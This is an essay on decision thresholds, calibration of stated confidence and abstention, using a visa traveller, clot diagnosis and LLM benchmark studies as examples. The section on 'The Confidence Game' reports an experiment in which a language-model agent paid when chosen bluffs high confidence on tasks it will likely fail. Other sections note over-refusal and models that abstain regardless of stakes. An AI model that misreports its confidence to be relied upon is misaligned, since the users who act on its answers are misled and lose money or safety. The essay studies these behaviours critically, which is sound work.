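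In a study of 8,138 emergency patients whose doctors had ordered a test for a clot, 1,666 had a doctor who thought a clot unlikely and also met eight simple criteria, such as being under 50 with a pulse below 100. Within 45 days, 16 of the 1,666 (1.0%) were found to have a clot or died. So doctors could reasonably have skipped the test for about a fifth of the patients, even though the disease can kill.

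### What higher stakes change

The formulas support more caution when the possible loss is larger. A more expensive flight doesn't change the entry rules, so p stays the same, but it increases the traveller's loss, which raises both the action threshold and the value of checking. The next table keeps her gain at $400 and her confidence at 90%.

| Loss if the answer is wrong | Action threshold | Most a perfect check is worth | Best choice with a $20 check |
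|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | $10 | Go without checking |
| $1,200 | 75% | $120 | Check |
| $12,000 | 96.8% | $360 | Check |

With $12,000 at risk, she shouldn't go without checking, even though she is as confident in the answer as before. The check can't be worth more than $360, because she can always avoid the loss by staying home. Since she would stay home without the check, its only value is the chance of learning that she can go after all.

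Wang and colleagues give a similar example. An AI agent has an address it stored sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can post routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

"Higher stakes" can also mean that both the gain and the loss grow. If both are ten times larger, the action threshold stays at 75%, but the $20 check is now worth its price at any confidence from 0.5% to 99.8%. If the gain grows faster than the loss, the threshold falls. This is why the calculated threshold for treating a clot is so low, and why the cautious choice in medicine may be to treat.

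A chatbot should therefore report the same confidence for an expensive trip as for a cheap one. If it reported 60% instead of 90% to make the traveller careful, the stakes would count twice, once in the confidence it reports and again in the confidence she requires before acting. The recommendation should change instead. For the expensive trip, the chatbot could tell her to read the embassy's page first, or decline to answer if its confidence is below a threshold its developer set in the prompt.

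All this assumes that the person who decides also bears the loss. A lawyer who is 95% sure of a citation should look it up if that costs less than 5% of the loss from a false one. If the loss is $3,000, the median penalty in Vaquill's count, the lookup is worth $150, far more than the cost of two minutes' work. If he thinks courts catch only one false citation in ten, the lookup is worth only $15 to him, and he may not bother. His client could lose enough to easily justify the check, but he may not count that loss.

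### When the check can be wrong

An embassy's page can be out of date, and a consular clerk can misunderstand the question. Suppose the traveller's check gives the correct result 95% of the time, whether or not she needs a visa. Checking is then worthwhile when confidence in the answer is between about 18% and 96.6%, compared with 5% and 98.3% for a perfect check. The lower limit changes most because an imperfect check can't make a very doubtful answer likely enough to act on. At 10% confidence, a confirmation would raise the probability that the answer is right only to 68%. That is still too low for her to go, so the check could not change her decision.

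Wang and colleagues prove that when a check is imperfect, the best choice can change as the stakes grow, from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check. At 90% confidence, the traveller should go without checking if she has less than $400 to lose, and check first if she has between $400 and about $64,400 to lose. Above that, she should stay at home without checking, because even a confirmed answer would leave a 0.6% chance of a ruinous loss.

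The study also tested a program that makes this kind of calculation before each action of a simulated agent. The program spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. But both were very cautious. The program allowed 44% of the proposed actions, and the fixed policy allowed 39%.

Medical tests can fall short in the same way. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* found that, by the 1.8% threshold, a negative CT scan and a negative blood test together were not enough to rule out a clot in patients who were likely to have one before testing. Such patients may need further tests.

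Treating every check as a yes or no can also make it look less useful than it is. Many medical tests give a graded result, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that thresholds that ignore this lead to too little testing. For the traveller, a page that names her passport and is dated last week should count for more than a vague, undated one.

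Sometimes the check is less reliable than the answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, people were right less often than if they had followed it. The most accurate policy was to accept the confident predictions automatically and send the uncertain ones to people. But when a wrong answer loses three times what a right one gains, as on the trip, it makes sense to check some fairly confident answers too, provided the check is good.

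### When doing nothing has a cost

Staying at home can also involve a loss. Suppose the trip is to a friend's wedding, and missing it would be as bad for the traveller as losing another $200. A successful trip is now worth $600 more than staying at home. Being refused at the border is still $1,200 worse than staying at home, since she misses the wedding either way. The action threshold therefore falls from 75% to 66.7%. The $20 check becomes worth buying at 3.3% confidence instead of 5%, and the upper limit stays the same, so she should still check at most levels of confidence.

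The formula can account for the harm of not acting, as long as G and L measure the difference from doing nothing. *The threshold model revisited* does this for medicine by comparing four outcomes, with and without treatment and with and without the disease. The gain from treating then includes avoiding the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when patients are severely ill, which is a reason to treat them at a lower probability of disease. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, which need less confidence to answer when refusing carries a penalty.

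### When nobody can state the gain and the loss

Few travellers could say what a trip is worth to them in dollars, and patients would find it even harder to value an operation that way. According to the study of tuberculous meningitis, there is no consensus on how best to determine the threshold for treatment, and doctors and patients weigh the risks differently.

A rough estimate of the stakes and the probability is often enough. The action threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so it is 75% if the loss is three times the gain and 90% if it is nine times. A cheap check makes even the ratio less important. If the traveller's loss could be from $600 to $2,400, her action threshold could be from 60% to 86%, but a $20 check would be her best choice throughout that range if she is between 5% and 96.7% sure. She doesn't need an exact probability either. *Classification with Rejection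 Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that, in the example with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%.

Someone else can also set the threshold in advance. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* gives this as the appeal of Pauker and Kassirer's method, because the doctor then only has to estimate the probability of disease and compare it with the fixed threshold. A travel company could similarly decide to look up the official entry rules before every non-refundable booking. A fixed threshold is harder to defend for an operation, because patients differ in what they fear.

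Rough figures help much less when there is no check. Suppose the woman with the bad knee feels a needless operation would be one to four times as bad as a useful one would be good. Her action threshold is then between 50% and 80%. If her doctor puts the chance that surgery is right for her at 70%, she can't decide until she has thought harder about how much she would regret each mistake.

The estimated probability may also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A traveller who trusts a stated confidence of 99% should skip the $20 check. If only 90% of the answers given with that confidence are right, skipping the check costs her $100 on average.

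## Calibration when errors are costly and outcomes arrive late

In the Psychonomic Society podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer recalls using an action threshold to decide where to send his opinion articles. He asked GPT which publications had more than a 30% chance of accepting one. He followed its advice, and the acceptance rate was closer to 5%. His threshold was sensible, but he applied it to a wrong estimate and found out only after he had spent the time. This is one person's story about an older model.

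People depend even more on a model's stated confidence when they have more to lose. One possible response is to have models state lower confidence in those cases.

### Should stated confidence fall as the stakes rise?

The main argument against this, already made about the traveller's more expensive flight, is that higher stakes don't make an answer less likely to be right. But higher stakes sometimes come with a harder question. A patient with failing kidneys who takes six medicines has more to lose from a wrong dose than a healthy patient, and the right dose is also harder to work out. Confidence in the answer should be lower for her, but only because the answer is less likely to be right.

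Users also differ in what they stand to lose, and the model usually lacks that information. Suppose it lowers its stated confidence from 90% to 60% for the traveller's $1,200 trip. If she can check the answer for $20, the change does no harm, because she should check at either figure. If she can't check, she stays at home and gives up an average gain of $240. Lowering the number therefore does the most harm when nobody can verify the answer in time, which is the situation it was meant to help with.

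On a yes-or-no question, lowering confidence in one answer raises confidence in the other. In the worst case of the blood clot example, treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of a clot is above 22.2%. If a model is 80% sure there is no clot, it implies a 20% chance of one, so the doctor shouldn't treat. If it reports 70% to be cautious, the implied chance rises to 30%, and the doctor would give the patient a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the model is instead 30% sure there is a clot but cautiously reports 20%, the doctor would withhold the drug from a patient who should get it.

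There is a respectable case on the other side. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that what looks like over- or underconfidence in people can be mathematically optimal given the rewards they face, for example when they most want to avoid confident errors. The Brier score, a common measure of stated probabilities, shows how this works. It is the squared gap between the stated confidence s and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

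p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²,

which is smallest when s = p. Honesty is therefore the best policy, and it stays the best policy if a developer multiplies the whole penalty by ten for medical questions. But if the developer triples only the penalty for wrong answers, the best report becomes p / (p + 3(1 − p)). A model that is 90% sure should then say 75%.

A user could turn 75% back into 90% if she knew both this formula and the loss the model had assumed for her question. She usually won't know the assumed loss, so in practice lowering confidence destroys information. Multiplying the whole penalty seems much better, because it gives high-stakes questions more weight in training without changing what 90% means.

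*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may overtrust a precise confidence figure even if the model is well calibrated on average. Changing how the interface presents confidence, for instance by adding how many similar answers turned out right, would address this better than lowering the figure for high-stakes questions. Overtrust affects low-stakes questions too, and a lower figure would mislead everyone who reads it correctly.

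The best argument for caution is that nobody has thoroughly tested how accurate answers are when stated with very high confidence. Suppose a developer can't tell whether answers stated at 99% are right 99% or 90% of the time, and thinks both equally likely. The chance that such an answer is right is then 94.5%, and the model should report that figure. It should report the same figure when the stakes are low, although the difference between 94.5% and 99% matters much more to someone who needs 95% confidence to act. On balance, stated confidence shouldn't fall because the stakes rise, but high stakes are a good reason to test the model more thoroughly.

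### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It announced the current version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new Spec includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Read together, these allow the stakes to change what a model does but not how certain it says it is.

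An earlier version, from February 2025, was more explicit about stakes. It said models should take particular care to express uncertainty where a wrong answer could do major harm, while still offering a best guess if they had one. That could mean mentioning doubts that would not be worth mentioning if little were at stake, which is sensible. It could also mean sounding less sure than the evidence warrants, which has all the problems described above. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He also quotes a passage that favours the first reading. It says GPT should raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but warns against "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. A model that quietly lowered a number to keep the traveller at home would be doing what the passage warns against.

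Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character the company wants its model Claude to have, is clearer on this point. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should acknowledge relevant uncertainty and avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. This rules out both bluffing and understating confidence to be safe.

These documents describe the behavior the companies want, which users don't always get. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI tested its models against earlier guidance, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole range of rules, so a user can't infer from them whether answers given with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time.

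### Calibration for the decision at hand

Measures of calibration usually average over all of a model's answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 60% confidence on 900 of them and gets 540 right, which is perfect calibration. It states 97% confidence on the other 100 and gets 85 right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is only 1.2 points, which looks excellent.

Suppose a user would gain $400 from a right answer and lose $7,600 from a wrong one, so her threshold for acting is 95%. She acts only on the 100 answers stated at 97%. If 97% of those answers were right, she would gain an average of $160 per decision, but she actually loses an average of $800. The 900 well-calibrated answers don't help her because she never acts on them.

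In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed a standard that fits her situation better. A set of forecasts meets it if the people who use them can correctly work out from them how much they will lose, on average, by acting on them. For a user who acts only on answers above a confidence threshold, the average stated confidence must match the share of right answers both above the threshold and below it. The same model can therefore pass for one user and fail for another. Someone with a threshold of 50% would act on all 1,000 answers described above, expecting 63.7% to be right, and 62.5% would be.

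A model can also be well calibrated overall but overconfident on one kind of question. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, 80 about programming and 20 about visas. If it gets all the programming answers and 15 of the visa answers right, it is perfectly calibrated at 95%. But the traveller asks only about visas, and a quarter of those answers are wrong. A useful test for her would include only visa answers stated near 95%, and there may not be many of those.

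### What the newest measurements show

Recent tests suggest that some models do badly at the top of the confidence scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 as they answered questions that required them to work as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The exact gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the grading, since a provisional rescoring changed some answers from wrong to right, but a substantial number of confident errors remained under every scoring the researchers tried.

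In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then gave a probability of success for each and tried to settle them. Its probabilities were far too high, but more often than not it rated the conjectures it resolved above those it didn't. Its ranking could therefore help someone choose which conjecture to try first, but the percentages were too unreliable to use in deciding whether to pay for an attempt.

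The overconfidence may come partly from how the model chose the conjectures. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problems with high estimates will include many that it overrated. A user who acts only when the model's confidence is above 95% selects answers in the same way, so she should expect more wrong answers than the model's overall record suggests, unless its confidence already allows for this.

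ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 slightly older models on 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds. The results varied a lot by kind:

| Kind of question | What the models' confidence was like |
|---|---|
| Multi-step calculations | Well calibrated for nearly all models |
| Where objects end up after being moved | Severe overconfidence in the worst model |
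| Recalling a specific word from a known book | Severe overconfidence in the worst model |
| Facts no model could know, such as a kiosk's colour on a given day | Strong models said 25% but were right more often |

Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, scored worst at 0.367, so a user can't assume that a more recent model is better calibrated.

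The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones. Of the three imaginary visa models described earlier, A and B are both perfectly calibrated, yet A scores 0.165 and B scores 0.1875 (lower is better). A low score therefore doesn't establish that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

None of the four kinds of question resembles a question about a visa rule, a legal precedent or a diagnosis. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cautions that calibration may carry over poorly to specialised fields. A model's good calibration on calculations is therefore weak evidence that its confidence in legal citations is reliable.

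### Two hundred cases

It takes a surprising number of answers to find out whether 95% means 95%. If n independent answers are each right with probability p, the usual margin of error for the measured accuracy is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.95, the margin falls to 3 points when n is about 203 resolved cases, and a developer can then say that accuracy is probably between 92% and 98%. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take more than 1,800 cases.

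A margin of three points either way matters a great deal at the top of the scale. A user loses on 8 answers in 100 at 92% accuracy but on only 2 at 98%, so her losses from errors could differ fourfold. The traveller should skip her $20 check only if the answer is more than 98.3% likely to be right. Even a model that made no mistakes would need to give about 180 answers to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that its accuracy is above that threshold.

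Existing tests fall well short of this. ConfidenceBench has 50 questions of each kind, so even if a model stated 95% confidence on all of them, the margin would be about 6 points. Each model answered every question three times, but repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* has 99 short questions per model, which gives a margin of about 4 points on the same assumption. But models state confidence near 95% on only some answers. If they do so on one in five, a developer needs about 1,000 resolved questions on each subject.

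A developer can grade 200 visa answers overnight, but medical advice can take years to test. Suppose a clinic tells 100 patients a year that there is a 95% chance their pain won't return within twelve months. The clinic needs two years to collect 200 forecasts and another year to learn the last outcomes. Twenty such clinics could collect the forecasts in about five weeks, but they would still have to wait a year for the last outcomes.

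The model may be out of date by the time its answers can be checked. ConfidenceBench appeared in July 2026 with results for GPT-5, the same month that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The researchers already knew the answers to that test, so they did not have to wait for outcomes. When outcomes take a year, a developer will often have to rely on an older model's record, and should say so.

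Outcomes also come in only from users who acted, which can make an overconfident model look well calibrated. Suppose 1,000 travellers get an answer from a model, with 95% confidence, that they don't need a visa, and 900 of the answers are right. Half of the travellers check the embassy's page, and the 50 of them who got wrong answers cancel. The other 950 travel, and 900 get in. The recorded accuracy is then 94.7%, almost the same as the model's stated confidence, although its true accuracy was 90%. Collecting more reports from travellers wouldn't fix this. The developer would have to check a random sample of all the answers, including those that nobody acted on.

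### When a model gains from being chosen

Even a model that can estimate its chances of success well may not report them faithfully if it benefits when people rely on it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this with a two-round game. A user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to try. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports high or low to the user. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user learns how well it did only if she hires it.

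Fully honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium, because a fee-seeking agent always has some reason to depart from it. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure, so the agent could bluff without penalty. An agent with a reputation to protect may bluff less often, but it still bluffs.

The researchers then used a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, as the agent. They told it its true chance of success, either 15% or 85%, so it had nothing to estimate. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that a user who believed such reports would lose 68% of the benefit she could have got from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain, because she still couldn't tell which confident reports were bluffs. This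 supports the worry that a model destroys information when it distorts its confidence in either direction.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once when asked plainly and once as the agent in the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
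| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Right answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Right answers among those stated at 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The last row matters most to someone who acts only on confident answers. Those answers were right 86.8% of the time without the game and 74.0% of the time with it. Their average confidence was about 98% in both conditions, so she could not have seen the difference in accuracy. For the $1,200 trip, whose action threshold is 75%, acting on these answers would gain the traveller $189 on average without the game and lose her $16 with it. Even without the game, the accuracy of the most confident answers was about 11 percentage points below their stated confidence.

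Lower accuracy accounts for nearly two thirds of the extra overconfidence under the incentive. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 points, while its stated confidence rose by only 3.5. Arghal and colleagues tried several changes to the game prompt but could not establish why accuracy fell. The loss of discrimination is easier to interpret, because more than half of the confidence reports in the game were exactly 100%, which gives a user little help in telling which answers are more likely to be right.

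The experiment also covers only one model and one subject. No real person decided whether to hire the model, and nobody played the second round of the mathematics game. The researchers described the payoffs in the prompt and did not train the model on them. In the version where the model knew its chances, the share of bluffs ranged from 56% to 86% depending on how the researchers described the game and what they asked for. The study shows that a model can distort its confidence when told that it gains from being chosen, but not that commercial chatbots do this to their users.

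Ordinary training could create a similar incentive without anyone intending it. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may tend not to express uncertainty because developers tune them to human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound sure. Late verification would make this worse. A traveller might rate a visa answer weeks before she reaches the border, so a confident wrong answer can earn the same rating as a confident right one. For questions like hers, developers should leave early ratings out of training and score the model's stated confidence against the official rules instead.

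## Declining to answer when an error would cost too much

A model can also protect the traveller by declining to answer. Most tests of AI models discourage this because they measure accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model that is only 5% sure of an answer still scores higher on average by giving it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. The table shows how the two models would score per 100 questions if a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer carried a penalty.

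| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| Always declining | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.09 per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower on accuracy because it declined more often, not because it knew less. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

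### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L and abstaining earns 0, the gain in the action threshold is 1, so the model should answer only when

p > L / (1 + L).

If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer mean the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively. Instead of penalizing errors, the prompt can offer credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and a wrong answer earns nothing, the confidence threshold is again 75%.

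The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, each model abstained more whenever the threshold rose. But at the 75% and 90% thresholds, which carry penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstained. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

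They also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the remedy lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, it raised every model's score (for example, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5). With no penalty, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so they used the second attempt to pick the better answer, which also helped slightly.

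Newer models do much better when wrong answers count against them. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, currently ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an Index score of 67 and 79% of answers right. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning that they were right barely more often than they were wrong. If the Index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as this suggests, Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% of the questions and declines about 9%. The same answers would score 43 if each wrong answer lost 3 points, but −29 if it lost 9, the penalty that corresponds to a decision needing 90% confidence. For such a decision, Fable 5.2 would still have to decline more often than it does on this test.

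Scores from different dates may not be directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October. Its general ranking of models still gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations. But a low hallucination rate is not enough either. On an earlier leaderboard for its *AA-Omniscience* test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. This tiny model probably achieved that by declining to answer nearly all the questions it didn't know, which would be most of the test.

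### Willingness to abstain and sensitivity to stakes

A travel company could write a threshold of 75% into its assistant's prompt for an ordinary fare and 97% for a very expensive one. This helps only if the assistant becomes more cautious at 97%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 12 versions of small open models (four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training).

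Moon gave each version 500 factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule at several thresholds, then repeated the test with an added instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Threshold in the prompt | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
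| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the models' abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should make models abstain more, lowered abstention by just 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

The models had become willing to abstain without becoming sensitive to the stakes. Someone who ran the test only at 75% would see abstention jump and might mistake that for caution about serious errors. An assistant like this would decline to answer the traveller with a refundable ticket about as often as the one with $12,000 at risk.

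Low confidence could explain part of this. If a model assigns nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain on nearly everything at all three thresholds, and an abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase. But such low confidence would have been too pessimistic. A calibrated confidence signal taken from the same models supported answering 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers were right. Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the extra line, leaving more room for an increase, but raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

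Without the extra line, the models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. This inconsistency affected an average of 13.5% of questions, and 40% in the worst case. A model that followed the rule with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would not do this, although the wording of the threshold may have changed the estimate.

To find out whether the models merely lacked a good estimate of how likely their answers were to be correct, Moon gave them one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. So better calibration alone would probably not have made these models follow the rule.

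The four models in Kalai and colleagues' test were small, and they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Larger models seem to respond more. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with thresholds from 0% to 100%. According to Moon, the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so the most likely one must have had at least a 25% chance of being right, and a model following the rule would never have abstained at that threshold. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice.

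Wording mattered for the larger models too. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time when the threshold was 100%. A developer who tested only the first prompt would have concluded that Gemma could hardly abstain.

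Yet Gemma clearly uses some internal signal of confidence. The researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguished its confident answers from its doubtful ones, then added or subtracted that pattern while Gemma was answering. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7% when they raised it. The larger models' weak point may therefore be how they compare their confidence with a threshold in the prompt, more than the confidence itself. None of these results covers the newest models, so a developer would have to run the same test, with at least two thresholds, on the model it plans to use.

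### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can have ordinary software apply the threshold instead of asking the model to follow it. The model always gives its best answer. In a separate chat, the software prompts the model to judge whether that answer is correct and reads the probability it assigns to "true". The software then uses questions whose right answers the developer already has to convert this probability into a realistic estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. It shows the user the answer only if the estimate is above the threshold, so raising the threshold can never lead to more answers.

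Moon tried this on the same 12 versions. They answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. The software scored clearly better at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of.

The bigger problem is that the conversion may not work on new questions. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which deliberately includes questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the software let through 29% of the answers and did worse than always abstaining. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the software abstained too often but still did better than the "I abstain" line at 50%.

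Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty with a more complex method in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge which of the original model's answers were right, and compared it with a simpler filter like Moon's. They averaged the results across thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong answers among those given | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong answers among those given |
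|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the source of its training questions, the trained judge released more answers than the filter, and fewer of them were wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it still beat the filter on average but scored slightly lower than it would have by always abstaining. The automatic grading had marked some right answers as wrong. After Terven and colleagues corrected a sample of the grades, the score was too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than abstaining.

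An outside threshold therefore needs graded questions of the kind users will ask. Moon found that one model, OLMo 3 7B, needed more than 100 to beat always abstaining at a threshold of 75%, and that about 200 were enough. Collecting that many is easy for visa answers, but a clinic still waiting for its patients' outcomes would have to use a conversion taken from other questions, and these filters failed in that situation.

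Training a model to follow the threshold could avoid the extra step, but the learned behavior can be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain at two stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon also asked it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 90%.

### When refusing has a cost

In UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues also count what the user loses by getting no answer. If a question has an answer and the model refuses it anyway, the refusal costs C. The average score from answering is then at least as high as the score from refusing when

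p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C.

Adding L to both sides gives p(1 + L) ≥ L − C, so the model should answer when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3 (L = 3), the confidence threshold for answering is 75% when refusing loses nothing, 50% when it loses 1 point and 25% when it loses 2. When refusing loses as many points as a wrong answer, the model should answer however unsure it is.

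Half of the benchmark's 15,000 questions have an answer. The rest should be refused, for example because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. A right answer or a justified refusal scores 1. Lei and colleagues set C at 2 and gave each question its own L, with a median of 2 and a maximum of about 105. Under the formula, the threshold for an answerable question ranges from zero, for at least half of the L values, to about 97% for the largest.

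They compared 20 models in October 2026, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Their overall measure, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1. It rewards useful answers and justified refusals, and penalises errors according to how serious they are. The results for four of the models show how UtilityAUC can differ from accuracy.

| Model | Share of all questions answered | Right on questions with an answer | Refused when it should | UtilityAUC |
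|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 42.7% | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 49.9% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5 | 53.2% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.4% | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on questions that had an answer, but 13 models had a higher UtilityAUC. It answered far more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which helped it in subjects where mistakes were minor but hurt it more where they were serious. It also answered many questions it should have refused. Turning on reasoning had a similar effect in the four models Lei and colleagues tried. All four solved more of the answerable questions but refused fewer of the others, and MiMo V2.5's overall score fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

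Telling models to consider the consequences didn't reliably help. In three of four models, a plain reminder that they could refuse worked better than an instruction to first weigh each question's risk. This fits Moon's finding that permission to abstain changes behaviour more than information about the stakes does.

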